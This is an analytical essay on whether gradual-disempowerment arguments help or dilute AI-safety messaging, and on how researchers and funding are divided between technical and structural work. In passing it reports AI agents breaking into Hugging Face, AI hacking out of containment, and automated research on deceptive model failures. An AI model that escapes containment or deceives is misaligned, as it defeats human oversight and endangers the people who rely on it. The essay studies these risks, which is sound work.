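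A larger study tested which messages would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and messages about inequality also did poorly.

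Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in AI risk communication, recommend starting from everyday concerns to build public demand for regulation. But none of their themes linked job losses to a permanent loss of influence. A campaigner could follow their advice by talking only about jobs, which is what supporters of the dilution view fear. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, but retraining cannot solve the problem that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

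*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment about one part of the slow mechanism. Some participants read about the benefits of AI in public administration, along with a warning about depending on it too much and eroding the state's human capacity. The researchers predicted that the warning would lower people's sense of control and trust in government. The experiment does not compare this warning with a takeover scenario.

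Focus groups in the summer of 2026 bear more directly on the bridge view. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a plan to begin with present concerns about AI and use the credibility this gained to introduce catastrophic risks. In July, researchers supported the case for catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives. In August, they replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and participants stopped dismissing the risks as fearmongering.

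The groups were small and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the July result is evidence against the idea that starting with familiar harms will get people to take unfamiliar ones seriously. Participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and a real incident then did more than the familiar opening to make catastrophe believable. But the catastrophes in the script were misuse and rogue AI, and a script that led from job losses to permanent disempowerment might have worked better.

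Incidents may have reduced any advantage slow accounts had. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, although they worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Concern about AI's effect on work seems less partisan, since a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found it in both parties. Conservatives may therefore still be more receptive to a slow account.

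Some critics now accept the incidents but reject the stories built on them. In *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer for plaintiffs suing AI companies, dismisses science-fiction scenarios because they don't point to realistic policy changes. Yet he has no reason to flatter the industry, and he still grants that AI systems could plausibly hack their way out of containment.

### What would count against a slow account

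Accounts of gradual disempowerment are hard to test against the visible trends that make them believable. Companies laid people off and lobbied governments long before AI, so more of either doesn't show that people are permanently losing their influence. And if wages hold up and services improve, a supporter can answer that this is the comfortable early stage Duvenaud describes, so neither good nor bad news is much evidence for these accounts.

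Duvenaud has conceded that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very vague, because testing them requires defining what a group wants and what would otherwise have happened.

The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, contained predictions specific enough to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and later raised this to about 75%. The comparison makes the abrupt account look somewhat more testable than it is. These grades measure how fast AI is improving, which is little evidence of whether it will seize power, and a year without a takeover doesn't rule one out the next year. But the forecasters made claims that could have turned out wrong, and they published the results when progress was slower than predicted.

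Supporters of slow accounts could do something similar. Suppose AI took over most of the work in a democracy, and taxes on wages shrank to a small share of revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the government would become less responsive to people who owned little. If those people kept winning costly concessions from the owners of AI over several elections, and officials carried them out, that would count heavily against the claim that governments look after people because they depend on people's work.

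Evidence about the premise could come sooner. If displaced workers keep finding jobs that employers really need people to do, even as AI improves, the change is an ordinary one, however painful. Duvenaud also expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge and then fail to do so, because competition leaves them no workable way to slow automation. If a country limited automation for ten years without falling behind its rivals, that would be evidence against his prediction.

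Two projects might make the claims more precise. Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud and several colleagues are training a language model only on text written before a date such as 1930, to see how well it can predict later headlines. They could then use the same methods with a current model to forecast the 2030s. Predicting past headlines would test the methods on real history, but no past society could do without human labor, so methods that succeed there might not work for the 2030s.

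### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument by examining whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. Their article, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in PNAS.

Three online survey experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 from the United Kingdom. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

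The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

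Safety supporters have drawn a stronger conclusion from this than Hoes did. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

Her caution is justified, because people can raise one rating on a survey without lowering another. But legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so whatever they use on extinction isn't available for problems like biased hiring software. Testing people after they read headlines once also doesn't show how years of coverage affect the priorities of officials and donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals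 but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

Proponents of the dilution view fear the opposite effect, that talk of jobs and institutions will draw attention away from takeover. The experiments don't address this either. One of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read about immediate harms, so the same design could test it, but their article concentrates on the effects of existential headlines. No group read about slow disempowerment.

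To find out whether warnings about extinction distract institutions, researchers would have to track grants, regulators' staffing and committee hearings over several years, and separate the effect of the warnings from other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that talk of extinction need not have caused the surge of investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction as development sped up. If funding for work on bias fell after 2023, researchers would likewise have to consider other explanations before blaming warnings about extinction.

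## Dividing people between technical and governance work

People who hold the dilution view worry about losing researchers as well as public attention. Few people can do good alignment research, and one who starts writing about taxes and elections has less time for making AI systems safe. People who hold the bridge view expect gradual-disempowerment arguments to bring in economists, historians and political scientists who would never otherwise have worked on alignment. Both could be right, since a field can gain newcomers while losing experienced people. The two sides disagree about how many people would join or leave, and how useful they would be in their new work.

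### Why some want more political thinking

Before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, Richard Ngo argued that AI safety needed people who could think about the next 20 years of politics, a subject he thought the movement had neglected in favor of the far future. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston before the 2024 US election, he said AI safety had entered its third wave. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the basic ideas. In the second, they founded organizations and made bold bets, because a few huge successes could make up for many failures. The third began when AI safety started to influence governments. This made mistakes more dangerous, because someone who shapes AI regulation badly can do enormous harm, whereas a start-up that fails only goes bust.

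He used environmentalism as a warning. He said it had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, although he told his listeners to take such claims at about 80% of their stated strength. He could imagine AI safety doing similar damage. For example, a government might centralize control of AI to keep it from terrorists, which might make an AI takeover easier. He suspected that half the people in AI safety would end up making things worse without anyone knowing which half, and better experiments on language models wouldn't answer that question.

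This is an argument for political expertise in general, because someone drafting a treaty against abrupt takeover needs such expertise as much as someone studying states that no longer depend on taxpayers. Ngo also didn't say how many technical researchers should change jobs.

Ngo's talk also illustrates a risk of changing fields. He warned that he was well outside his expertise, then blamed regulation for Europe's slow growth, showing a chart on which the US economy had grown by 55% since 2000 and the EU's by 35%. A commenter replied that the US population had grown by about 20% in that time and the EU's by about 5%, which accounts for almost the whole gap. Ngo had invited corrections, so the exchange worked as he intended, but an economist would probably have checked population first.

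In early 2025, though, Kulveit estimated that fewer than ten economists took the slow problem seriously, and he attributes the neglect partly to career and funding incentives. An economist might avoid the problem because promotion depends on papers that other economists want to publish, and few of those economists study a world in which AI does almost every job. A young machine learning researcher can join an AI company and do safety work that also improves its products, but no company makes money by keeping workers necessary. If incentives like these cause the neglect, we can infer little from it about how important the problem is, and funders could recruit economists without taking anyone from alignment.

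### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, is more cautious in its profile of gradual disempowerment. It says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, and finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It also doesn't know which interventions would work best.

The profile gives four reasons someone might rank the problem low. Advanced AI might help people solve it once they have avoided the other risks, which is close to Tom Davidson's view. The harm might be real but fall short of an existential catastrophe. There might be no good solutions. And a future in which people had lost power might be about as good as the alternatives.

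These doubts have different consequences for someone choosing a career. If AI will help people deal with the problem, alignment research is also the best way to work on gradual disempowerment. If there are no good solutions, more researchers will achieve little, even if few people work on the problem now. Someone who thinks the harm is real but limited could still reasonably work on it, for the same reasons people work on labor policy.

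80,000 Hours thinks some people should probably focus on gradual disempowerment, mainly through research to understand it better, but it doesn't tell alignment researchers to switch. It expects governance jobs aimed at the problem to matter more later, when researchers know what to recommend. Besides machine learning, it suggests backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science.

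### Counting people and money

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Non-technical work grew much faster, but its growth picked up around 2023, two years before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published, so the paper can't have started the shift. Technical work still doubled, though it might have grown more if fewer people had gone into policy.

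Neither of McAleese's lists has a category for structural work. Three organizations come close: Forethought, with 8 people; ACS, Kulveit's group, with 5; and Formation Research, which studies the risk of locking in a bad future, with 2. Some of these 15 people also work on other things. McAleese puts ACS and Formation Research on the technical list. He also counts all 15 people in David Krueger's group as technical, although Krueger co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". It would be hard to show with these categories that slow-risk arguments were drawing people away from technical research.

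The totals are also rough. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list. Another reader thought undercounting was the bigger error, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to a safety organization. The three leading machine learning conferences accepted 370 papers on AI safety in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and most such papers come from researchers with no identifiable tie to a safety organization or funder. The true number of technical researchers is therefore probably well above 600.

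Funding has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, covers 13 funders. Its figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total.

Manifund gives no figure for gradual disempowerment, and few funders name anything like it. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which started in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years, covers power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior, alongside subjects such as loss of control and cybersecurity. The Transformative AI Fund, which expects to give $4 million this year, includes "post-AGI governance". The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $31 million in grants through a Freedom Track and $8 million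 through a Fairness Track, but those names don't show how much went to work on slow risks. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a program on AI's economic effects, separate from its program on AI resilience. An economist who studies how job losses could weaken democracy might fit neither program well.

Some funding rules give applicants a reason to keep the existential part of the argument. Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organizations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. An applicant who wanted to study wages and voting would have to explain how those topics relate to such risks.

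With budgets growing this fast, a grant to an economist probably doesn't prevent an alignment researcher from being funded. Increasing the number of experienced researchers within a year is harder than increasing funding, so the dispute over people is more serious than the one over money.

### Who the new programs attract

In July 2025, Kulveit, David Duvenaud, Raymond Douglas and Nora Ammann organized a workshop on what kinds of society could last after AGI. Schaeffer (2025) published notes on it as *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes talks by 13 people. Only two are affiliated with social science or law departments: Morgan MacInnes (political science, University of Toronto) and Kirthana Singh Khurana (law, University of British Columbia). Most of the others already worked on AI, including Ngo, who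 gave a keynote.

MacInnes's talk shows what someone from another discipline can contribute. MacInnes drew on work with Allan Dafoe about how technology has led states to cut back welfare, and argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, arguing that if there are only two states, they can settle into an equilibrium that maintains welfare. They disagreed about when competition leaves governments little choice, and *Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on the claim that it does.

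A second workshop followed in San Diego that December. The draft program in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Duvenaud had also expected Atoosa Kasirzadeh to speak. One attendee thought there was still fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it was nobody's job to think about them.

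One of the more productive disagreements there was between people who think alignment is easy and want to solve what comes after it, and people who think alignment is hard and hope that arguments about gradual disempowerment will persuade others to halt AGI. The dilution view fits the first group reasonably well, since they have moved on from alignment expecting it to succeed. It doesn't fit the second group, who are using those arguments to try to stop the systems that alignment researchers fear.

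The third workshop took place in Berkeley in May 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invited people from machine learning, economics, political science and sociology to discuss political economy, the role of AI systems in society, and cultural and moral change. Duvenaud says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that he aims to "begin building a new field of research". He still knew of no plausible plan for protecting human interests after AGI, and worried that the first workshop would make it look as though experts were calmly handling the situation.

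MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months, has taken 446 fellows in four years. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The MATS page *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* describes a stream on gradual disempowerment led by Drago and Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. Fellows might look for an economic indicator that distinguishes temporary displacement of workers from permanent replacement, design a form of redistribution that a government couldn't easily withdraw, or look for ways to prolong the period in which people working with AI outperform AI alone.

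Drago and Laine want fellows with a strong background in economics, political theory, history, or new kinds of forecasting and analysis of AI. They list technical AI experience only as "nice to have". A historian who has never considered alignment could therefore join the stream, as the bridge view predicts. Of the two mentors, Laine had done AI safety research, including at MATS, while Drago studied history and politics and managed local election campaigns before going into AI governance.

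### The value of one more person

A simple model shows why it matters so much who moves. It assumes that the value of one more person equals a field's importance divided by the number of people already in it. This follows if a field's total value rises with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount. In this example, technical work has 600 researchers and an importance of 60, and structural work has 30 researchers and an importance of 10. The importance scores are invented, 600 is close to McAleese's count, and 30 is a guess.

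The next technical researcher then adds 60/600, or 0.10, and the next structural researcher adds 10/30, or 0.33. The structural researcher adds more, even though structural work is only a sixth as important, because it has a twentieth as many people. But an alignment researcher who switches to structural work may be much less effective in the new subject.

| Person | Value in technical work | Value in structural work |
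|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher, equally effective after moving | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Alignment researcher, half as effective after moving | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Alignment researcher, a quarter as effective after moving | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Economist, a twentieth as effective in technical work | 0.005 | 0.33 |

On these numbers, alignment researchers should stay where they are if moving would leave them less than 30% as effective. The economist's choice is easier than the table suggests, because technical alignment was never a realistic alternative. An economist who takes up governance work might otherwise have studied minimum wages, so the move doesn't take a researcher away from alignment.

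Each person who joins structural work also reduces how much the next one adds. If alignment researchers lost nothing by moving, the value of one more person would be equal in the two fields, at 0.11, after 60 had switched, which is a tenth of the technical field. If moving made them half as effective, about 34 should switch. If 70 economists joined instead, structural work would have 100 people and the next would add only 0.10, so even a perfectly adaptable alignment researcher would gain nothing by moving. So the more outsiders the slow account attracts, as the bridge view hopes it will, the less reason alignment researchers have to leave technical work.

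The result is sensitive to the numbers. If technical work really has 1,800 researchers, the next one adds only 0.03, and someone who would be a quarter as effective after moving should move after all. Political scientists who study oil states or labor economists who study bargaining power might also count as structural researchers, which would reduce the value of adding another. Anyone who thinks takeover is likely to come first would score structural work below 10.

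The 80,000 Hours profile's uncertainty about the importance of structural work is a reason for a few people to study the question. Suppose the importance is equally likely to be 2 or 18, which still averages 10. If it is 2, the next person adds 0.07, less than they would in technical work. If it is 18, the next person adds 0.60, and even an alignment researcher who was a quarter as effective would add 0.15. A few researchers might therefore help everyone after them choose between structural and technical work by finding out which case is true, though they might not succeed.

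The model's main weakness is that it always assigns more value to joining a more neglected field. A field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it, in which case the next person adds much less than 0.33. In a very small field, each new person can also add more as the field grows. One economist working alone on gradual disempowerment has nobody to check their models, referee their papers or hire their students, so the tenth economist might add more than the first.

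### When AI does the research

AI already does some technical alignment research. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had two people, and then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, look for better ways for a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant the stronger model reached its full ability. The people reached 0.23 in seven days and the Claude copies reached 0.97 in five more, but the results disappeared in production.

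In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described AI agents that worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception. Anthropic thinks automating this part of a model's training could soon become practical. But the tests were only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

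How this changes the comparison depends on whether AI does research on its own or makes researchers more productive. If unsupervised agents do as much work as another 600 technical researchers, the next person adds 60/1,200, or 0.05. The alignment researcher who was a quarter as effective in structural work should then move, since 0.08 is more than 0.05. If AI only makes each technical researcher four times as productive, the field does the work of 2,400 people and the next person adds the work of four. The value is still 0.10, so that researcher should stay.

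People might also become more valuable in technical work, because somebody has to decide whether to trust what the agents produce. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that much of alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because the main method is for people to think it through. If agents produce a very large number of conceptual arguments, there will be too few people who can spot the bad ones.

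Structural research has the same difficulty. An agent could model tax revenue or read thousands of pages on the history of welfare, but people would still have to judge its conclusions without an experiment to settle them. AI may therefore be slower to replace people in structural work. It could still help an alignment researcher learn economics. If that raised the researcher's effectiveness in structural work from a quarter to a half, moving there would add 0.17, which is more than even the original value of 0.10 for technical work.

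Safety organizations now mostly hire people who can run experiments quickly, but many expect that within two years people who can devise new research agendas will be more valuable. Those people are also the most likely to do well in structural work, so the two fields may end up competing for them. AI will probably take over the routine experiments first. The researchers who run those experiments may be the worst suited to political economy. One who was only a tenth as effective there would add 0.03, less than the 0.05 they would add by staying in technical work, even after agents had doubled the size of the technical field.
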